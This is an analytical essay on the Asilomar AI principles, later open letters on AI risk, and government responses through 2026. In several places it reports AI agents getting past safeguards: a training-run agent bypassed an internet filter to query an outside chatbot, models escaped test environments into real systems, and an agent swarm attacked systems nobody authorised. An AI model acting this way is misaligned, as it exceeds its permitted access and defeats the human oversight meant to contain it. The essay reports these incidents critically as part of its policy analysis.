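Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" for risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones. In 2017 no large AI company had a published procedure for deciding when a model had become too dangerous to release. Several now do, including Anthropic, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. The procedures are broadly similar. Each company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a set level.

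These frameworks sometimes affect what a company releases. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity capabilities. Limiting access in this way is the kind of planning and mitigation that principle 21 describes.

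The principle is nevertheless unlikely to be the main cause. Anthropic's policy, the first of the three, came more than six years after Asilomar but only six months after the release of GPT-4. By then, companies had much more capable models to worry about and governments had begun to ask questions.

Having a framework does not prove that a company complies with the principle. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe will disagree about whether a given framework is "commensurate" with it, so only a company that did no planning at all would clearly breach the principle.

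It is much easier to show that a company has broken its own framework than that it has broken the Asilomar principles, because a framework contains thresholds and procedures. But the company can also revise its framework. Anthropic did this in 2026, so the standard outsiders could have accused it of breaking was no longer in force.

### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve" in a way that could rapidly raise their quality. Such systems were hypothetical in 2017, but by 2026 companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research was done by AI systems.

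Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) claimed that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a post that September on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

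These figures come from the companies, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Code is an imperfect measure of progress because a model can write a lot of it without contributing any of the ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI systems clearly speed up parts of AI research. It is less certain that each generation speeds up the next enough to count as recursive self-improvement, although Amodei wrote in September that this was "starting to happen across the industry".

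A company accused of breaching principle 22 could point to the word "designed" and reply that it built a general assistant that happens to be good at programming. This reply is less convincing from a company that has announced a date for an automated AI researcher, though it could still argue that people choose the research priorities.

The word "strict" is also hard to apply. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much wider pause. One could cite the incident as evidence that the controls were too weak, or the pause as evidence that the company enforced them strictly. Principle 22 contains no test for deciding between these readings. Everyone could recognise a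 breach if a company ran an openly self-improving system with no controls, but the cases that have arisen are less clear.

### Do ethics codes change behaviour?

The best-known experiment on codes of ethics in computing found no sign that reading one makes people behave better. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios about ethical decisions at work. They told one group to consider the code when deciding, and observed no effect when they compared its answers with those of a control group.

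The experiment measured answers to imaginary situations after a single encounter with the code. It could have missed a small effect, or one that builds up over years as a code enters training courses and office arguments. The Asilomar principles also address companies and countries, not only individual programmers. But these differences give little reason to think the principles worked better than the ACM code, which is a detailed document for a profession and which the participants had just been told to use. A developer who signed a more general list online in 2017 would have had less reason to think of it at work.

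Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that AI development lacks four things that help those principles work in medicine. First, doctors share the aim of promoting a patient's health and must put that patient first, whereas AI developers work for firms whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine also has a long professional history from which doctors have learned what good conduct requires, and it has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Finally, doctors answer to courts and professional bodies, which can take away their right to practise.

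Medicine's safeguards give patients someone to complain to, though they have not prevented scandals. Nobody could expect a ruling on a complaint that a laboratory had ignored principle 5. Compliance was easier to enforce among the biologists of 1975 because the NIH, which funded most of their work, could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. Jobin and colleagues found the same weakness throughout the guidelines they collected, which left unclear who should oversee compliance, which principle should prevail when two conflicted, and how researchers were supposed to comply.

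### Critics and a defence

Garbowski (2017), a philosopher at the Catholic University of Lublin, made a similar criticism in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*. He objected that the principles did not define terms such as "beneficial" and "common good", although philosophers have argued about them for centuries. He wanted the drafters to define their central concepts, use them to build a consistent set of values that programmers could apply, and turn these values into law. Independent institutions would then check how the rules affected the industry. He considered the principles a good starting point, but not enough to make AI safe without strict regulation.

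The first of these demands is unrealistic, and Garbowski partly concedes this when he says that a single agreed framework may be impossible. People who disagree about the nature of the good can still agree on basic safety measures, such as brakes on a car. His demand for independent oversight is stronger, because oversight would help even if the definitions stayed rough. Amodei proposed something similar in September 2026, when he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

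Blue and Hogan object to how FLI made the principles as much as to their content. They argue that the process promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a central moral priority, and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. They also argue that it shut out the public and strengthened the industry's control over how AI would be governed.

The complaint about the public is well founded. FLI chose the guests, and outsiders could sign the finished list but not alter it. Blue and Hogan name several prominent AI ethics scholars who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. Their claim that nobody represented such concerns goes too far, since Kate Crawford, who studied discrimination by data-driven systems, was a guest. But the effect of a narrow guest list is visible in the text. Principle 12 gives people rights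 over the data they "generate" but, as the critics point out, not over data that others collect about them. People harmed by such data collection might have noticed the gap.

FLI could also have learned from the biologists' later doubts about their own model. In 2000, organisers of the 1975 conference met again at Asilomar with ethicists, lawyers, historians and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the group concluded that the original model no longer suited new technologies, because commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. Berg later warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for his approach. Companies already dominated much of AI by 2017, and several people at that year's Asilomar meeting ran or funded them.

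It is harder to show that the principles increased the industry's control. Principle 5 does leave safety standards to the teams that would have to follow them, and companies can point to voluntary principles when they want to avoid a law. But Blue and Hogan do not identify a law that the Asilomar list delayed or weakened, and FLI later asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs would not pause.

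The evidence against FLI's claims of influence also weakens the charge of agenda-setting. The guidelines of the next two years were overwhelmingly about transparency, fairness and privacy, so if the principles were a way to promote longtermism, they were not very effective. Only five of the 23 principles deal with longer-term issues. The influence that Blue and Hogan fear is more visible in the pause letter and the statement on extinction, both from 2023, than in the years just after Asilomar.

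The best defence of the principles is that they lent credibility to work on catastrophic risk, whether or not they governed anyone's conduct. In 2017 a researcher who wanted to do such work could show a sceptical colleague or head of department a list that named the risk, signed by Hassabis, Bengio and more than a thousand other AI researchers. Some people who had kept quiet about the subject had already learned at the conference that others shared their interest. The principles are too vague to be useful as rules, but the vagueness probably helped here, since a stricter text would have had fewer respectable signatures. The principles also gave FLI a sentence to quote when it argued that laboratories were neglecting something experts had accepted.

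This defence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal, and any change was incomplete. Six years later, the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still described the most severe risks as difficult to talk about. Its organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that the experts would all know about each other's concern and know that the others knew too. The Asilomar principles could not create common knowledge of concern about extinction, because someone might equally have signed them to support privacy, shared prosperity or a ban on robot weapons.

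## How did later open letters go further, and who signed them?

In the spring of 2023, FLI and the Center for AI Safety published statements that were much more sharply worded than the Asilomar principles. FLI called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems, while the Center for AI Safety warned of human extinction in a single sentence but proposed no remedy. Most of the major statements since then have combined a warning with a demand. The heads of the leading AI companies have been more willing to endorse the warnings than any demand that would stop their work.

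### The pause letter

FLI published its letter during a commercial race. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Microsoft had just built ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, and that its chief executive had announced "a race starts today". Google had shifted its attention to AI projects and shortened its reviews of new products. FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and executives before publishing it. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio both signed. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

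In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked readers whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter does not use the word "extinction", and someone worried only about propaganda therefore had a reason to sign it.

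FLI demanded a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. It wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

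FLI based its case partly on positions AI developers had already accepted, including Asilomar principle 20 and OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews and to limit the growth of computing power. FLI replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had not agreed to a date, so it could continue its work without contradicting its statement.

It would have been difficult to tell whether a company was complying with the letter. The letter covers systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but the Future of Life Institute's published answers to questions referred to models "larger than GPT-4". These are different rules, because a better-trained model can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders had no figure to compare with.

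No leading laboratory announced the pause. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, FLI co-founder Aguirre (2024) credited the letter with starting a global debate but still described the race as out of control and unregulated. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since written that slowing down made little sense in 2023.

### Why people signed it

The best evidence of what early signatories meant by signing is Struckman and Kupiec's study of 37 signatories, 21 of whom they interviewed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory at their own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

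Nearly all the contributors shared the view of Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, who doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Struckman and Kupiec claim that a large majority did not foresee an "apocalyptic scenario", but they took the phrase from one anonymous respondent and gave no count. The phrase could mean extinction or any very large disaster. The claim suggests that few of the contributors expected the worst, but it isn't precise enough to give a percentage.

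Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, signed even though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Others wanted to influence a particular audience. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach governments because he thought regulators would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not.

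Many of their worries were about AI ethics. Winfield was angry about the treatment of poorly paid workers who screen violent and abusive material for technology companies. Perilli disliked the idea of people worldwide using an assistant that reflected the outlook of a few young men at elite universities. Several contributors feared that a handful of companies would become more powerful than most states.

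The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to inspect a model's training data. He did not want OpenAI to "stop doing what it's doing", although the letter he had signed asked it to stop training more powerful models. James Koppel thought that nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance of it wiping out humanity. Moshe Vardi, who signed despite disagreeing with almost every line of the letter, suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

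### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

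The extinction statement was much easier for rivals to sign together than a call for a pause. If Altman had agreed to a pause and Hassabis had not, OpenAI would have lost ground to Google. The statement committed neither company to anything, so neither had to trust the other. The three men publicly accepted that the technology they were building might kill everyone, and kept building it. That can be consistent for someone who expects others to build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. But their signatures are evidence of what they believed, or were willing to be seen to believe, not of what they would do.

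People who put the probability of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign the sentence. The word "priority" is equally open to interpretation. The sentence ranks AI with nuclear war, which governments spend enormous sums to prevent, so taken literally it would require a great deal of money, but the Center did not specify how much or who should pay.

The statement was more successful at making views public. After Hinton and Bengio signed it in May 2023, it was no longer plausible to claim that serious AI researchers all dismissed the risk. Employees could also remind their companies of what the companies had conceded. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by current and former staff of leading AI companies, listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and added that the companies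 themselves had acknowledged these risks.

### Two demands in autumn 2025

More than two years after the pause letter, two more statements made demands. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the first, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). Its signatories urge governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult.

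The organisers deliberately left out the word "extinction" because they believed it would put off most of the former heads of state and organisations they were approaching. They listed more familiar dangers instead, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations had signed. The individuals included 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Kate Crawford, the researcher on discrimination who had been a guest at Asilomar in 2017, also signed.

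Several senior people at AI companies also signed the call for red lines on AI, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation. Signing was easier for them because the campaign does not endorse any particular limit, so a company employee could support the idea of red lines without knowing whether one would restrict the employer's plans. The organisers suggest examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons or on building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but they leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

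In the summer of 2026, the organisers reported six workshops in five countries, contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and encouraging remarks by politicians. With five months left before their own deadline, they reported no agreement among governments on a list of limits.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the second text, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

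The 2025 prohibition is a far stronger demand than a six-month pause, since it might never end. It is milder in that companies could keep improving their present products until they approach superintelligence, whereas in 2023 FLI asked laboratories to interrupt work they were already doing. FLI did not explain how anyone would recognise that point in advance, who would impose the prohibition, or how large a majority would count as a consensus. It mentioned "even potential human extinction" only in an introductory note, along with economic obsolescence and lost freedoms, so signatories can support the prohibition without agreeing on the reason for it.

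FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence drew an unusually wide range of signatories. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton and Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two well-known voices of the American right. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had found Asilomar principle 21 too vague, signed too. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

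Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed together in 2023, are not named in FLI's announcement. The business figures it lists are Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson of the Virgin Group, neither of whom runs an AI laboratory. Chief executives who are trying to build superintelligence could hardly sign a call to forbid it, and FLI wrote in its introductory note that many leading AI companies aimed to build it within a decade.

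Unions and religious groups joined in the following spring. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. FLI, another supporter, summarised its theme as a choice between machines that replace people in ever more roles and machines that strengthen them. A teachers' union can want machines that strengthen people without having a view on superintelligence, so the declaration's broad support is weaker evidence that the worry has spread than it might seem.

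### Letters from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives and chief scientists were among those who signed. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

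They were asking for the tools to slow AI development, not yet for an actual slowdown. Such tools might include ways for one country to check that another had slowed down. Someone who thought the current pace was fine could support this, just as a driver who doesn't want to stop still wants working brakes. The request also addressed the problem that had defeated the pause letter. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it, the companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might become necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone.

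In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reported a day later that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. Even so, almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories chose to remain anonymous. A copy of the list that a programmer posted online, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have disliked publicity.

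Fortune (2026) reported that over 1,300 people had signed by September, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The statement was probably not the main cause, since both companies were investigating cases in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, and that would have been reason enough to stop. Fortune added that both were said to be working on more powerful models.

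Amodei (2026) was the sole author of the next important text, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI systems had begun to contribute so much to building their successors that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

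Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, as bank supervisors sometimes do, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and study both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some forms of this would be legally difficult and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

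He distinguished this from a pause, since companies would keep training models. He said he had rejected a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He thought present models had the faults that researchers needed to study, and that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

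This is a good argument about alignment research, but it does not fully answer the pause letter. FLI also wanted time to set up regulators, auditors and liability rules, and legislators did not need a more dangerous model to start on those. The public and verifiable pause that FLI demanded would have required something like the inspectors Amodei proposed three years later.

The heads of rival companies responded within days. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk, who now ran the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support, while President Trump refused a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan in his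 reply. Altman had adopted the first step, which a company can take alone, and Musk had not mentioned any of the steps.

### October and November 2026

In October 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. The Russian technology site iXBT described their letter in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). They asked developers to cut models off from outside networks during testing, and they called for independent experts to supervise the tests and for a register of serious security incidents. A professor at the University of Toronto said that models breaking out of their test environments had directly prompted the appeal.

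These demands are more concrete than those in any earlier letter. For example, an inspector could quickly check whether a test computer had a network connection. The demands also do not depend on a belief in superintelligence, because a model that breaks into other people's computers is a problem at any level of intelligence. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, called the incidents engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat. That view is compatible with supporting the isolation of models during tests.

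Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation. He wanted laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, along with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and general rules for pacing the frontier. He still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He thought the right choices could make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on that claim, because a slower approach would only postpone the disaster if careful work could not make superintelligence safe.

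That month Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also warned that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but he proposed no specific measure in the reported remarks. The company heads had likewise warned of a grave risk in May 2023 without specifying a remedy.

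### How the texts compare

| Text | Claim about danger | Demand | Signatories | Company heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Catastrophic or existential risks need planning in proportion to their expected impact | General norms with no deadline | 5,720 | Hassabis and Musk signed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Profound risks, including loss of control of civilisation | Halt training above GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | Musk signed |
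| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Extinction, ranked with pandemics and nuclear war | Make it a global priority | Several hundred experts and public figures | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Human control will become harder; many other harms | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | None among the prominent names; OpenAI's chief scientist signed |
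| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | From economic obsolescence to possible extinction (introductory note) | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the FLI page | None among the names announced |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated research may speed up AI unpredictably | US support for tools to control the pace | 1,134 at launch, later over 1,300 | Chief executives among the signatories |
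| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Outside evaluators, then coordinated limits on the pace | One author | Amodei wrote it; Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Models escaping from test environments | Isolated testing, independent oversight and an incident register | 400 | None named in the report |

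Drafters usually left open any point that the signatories they most wanted would have refused to endorse. The Center for AI Safety wanted the heads of rival laboratories to sign, so its statement proposed no remedy. The call for red lines was aimed at statesmen, so it set a firm date but did not settle what governments should forbid. FLI's statement on superintelligence specifies what should be prohibited but sets no date. The pause letter was much more specific, naming the activity to pause, a minimum length and a fallback if companies refused. It did not win over the people who could have carried out the pause, but the public could at least see that no leading laboratory had announced one.

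In 2023 the company heads agreed that AI might cause human extinction, without committing to any action. By 2026 some of them supported a slowdown, which is a concrete demand but one that other companies and governments would have to share. Amodei based his case mainly on faster progress and recent incidents, which are easier to check than a probability of extinction.

### What a signature count can show

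The number of signatures is sometimes uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, but Aguirre counted "more than 30,000" after a year, and FLI's page now shows 31,810. The higher figure may have included signatures that FLI later rejected. For the statement on superintelligence, FLI's own pages list totals that differ by more than 60,000. The lower total, 71,390, includes 5,000 people who signed the same text through the campaign group Ekō.

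The number of signatories also depends on how hard the organisers work and how long they wait. On the day FLI launched the statement on superintelligence, CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported over 700 signatories. Mowshowitz soon found 32,214. The number grew because more people had heard of the statement and found a page where they could sign it, not because tens of thousands had changed their minds.

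The number of researchers who sign a statement doesn't show what share of the field agrees with it. Suppose there are 50,000 AI researchers in the world and 500 sign a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Perhaps only 1,000 researchers (2%) hold that view, and the organisers reached all of them and half signed. Or perhaps 40,000 (80%) hold it, but the organisers reached only 1,000 of them, and half signed.

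If every signatory is sincere, at least 500 of the 50,000 researchers, or 1%, hold the view. Hinton's signature alone would be enough to refute the claim that no leading researcher does. The 49,500 missing names prove very little, because some researchers disagree, some never saw the statement, and some never sign anything. Even the 1% minimum is unreliable when a text makes several claims, as the pause letter did, because some of the 500 might not believe the one about extinction.

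The employees' statement had a smaller pool of potential signatories, but it is not obvious whom to count. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom do not build advanced AI models. The 1,134 launch-day signatories would be a small share of all employees but a much larger share of those who train the models.

To estimate how common a view is, researchers have to choose a group of people first and then ask them. If 500 randomly chosen researchers all answered and 250 agreed with the statement, the true share would probably lie within about four percentage points of 50%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. How far that result applies to the whole field depends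 on whom the survey reached and who chose to answer, but the survey at least includes people who disagreed.

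## How did the concern reach governments and party politics?

Governments took up the concern in 2023, put much of it aside in 2025, and returned to it in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven online posts. By December the concern had become an issue in American party politics, but Congress had not passed a law about it.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

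OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. It surprised some experts. Anyone with an internet connection could try it, so politicians and voters no longer had to rely on experts to tell them what AI could do.

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks and had previously believed general AI was decades away. Explaining his change of mind to MIT Technology Review, Hinton said that for most of his career he had assumed artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain and would improve as they became more like it. He now suspected that they already learned in a better way. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had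 a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. Identical copies of a digital network can also study different material and then immediately share what they have learned, whereas people must teach one another slowly, in words. Like Omohundro, he feared that a system able to choose its own intermediate goals would discover that more control helps with almost any of them.

Yoshua Bengio had already signed FLI's pause letter that March. In blog posts and testimony to the US Senate that year, he said he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He warned that nobody knew how to make such a system reliably do what people wanted, and that even if somebody worked it out, a malicious or reckless person could still build a dangerous one. In 2015 he had worried about fear-mongering, but by 2023 he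 thought researchers, himself included, had been slow to accept the danger partly because it is painful to believe that one's own work may do harm.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had changed their minds mainly about how soon very capable machines might arrive. This weakened the old objection that progress was slow, but it was not direct evidence that people would lose control of such machines, and neither was ChatGPT's behavior. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and remained unconvinced. But a politician who had never read Bostrom could now learn that two of the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning were frightened by it.

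The British government moved fastest. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced an international summit. It was held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The word "unintentional" shows that their concern went beyond deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using chatbots.

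Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at about the same time, and several other countries followed. These government bodies test advanced models and study how to make them safer. Unlike a declaration, they came with a budget and permanent staff. But they could not block a model's release, and they depended on companies for access. President Joe Biden had also signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The next president could cancel the order, and the Republican Party promised to do so in its 2024 platform.

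The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out before the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish procedures for handling severe risks. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts. It described disagreement over loss of control, which some experts considered implausible, some considered likely, and others thought fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A government could cite the report for any of these views, but an official review that recorded such disagreement was still far from the reassurance the 2009 panel had suggested.

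### The retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for a summit that the French hosts named the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance told them that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, but China signed. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

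In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They retreated from safety work less than the new names suggest. The British government said its institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, which are subjects of AI ethics, but the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of advanced systems. The American centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and put a new emphasis on protecting American companies from foreign regulation.

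The main change in Washington was that officials came to fear China developing advanced AI first. On this view, safety rules that slow American companies are themselves a danger. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, recommended fewer regulations and faster construction of the data centres where companies train and run their models. But the plan also recommended more research on how to understand and control AI systems.

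Republicans did not always follow the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many senators were concerned about child safety or states' rights rather than superintelligence. California passed a law that September requiring large AI developers to publish their safety procedures. Trump responded in December with an executive order meant to discourage such state laws.

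### Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, as he had earlier at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. According to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

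Coxon's central claim was that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about their opinions, some of which he was in a position to know. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his further allegation that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but phrased things in public "to sound sensible". He also said that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, so he can't have meant everyone who builds AI.

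Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, Hubinger considered present models relatively low risk but worried about future ones that could improve themselves. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern tends to grow with seniority inside AI companies. These replies show that Coxon was not alone, but they came from people who chose to reply, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagreed and kept quiet.

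### How Congress responded

The two best-known senators to respond have very different politics. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who usually votes with the Democrats, said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who leads the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said on a television talk show that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning". It reminded him that Elon Musk had told him a year earlier that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10–20%.

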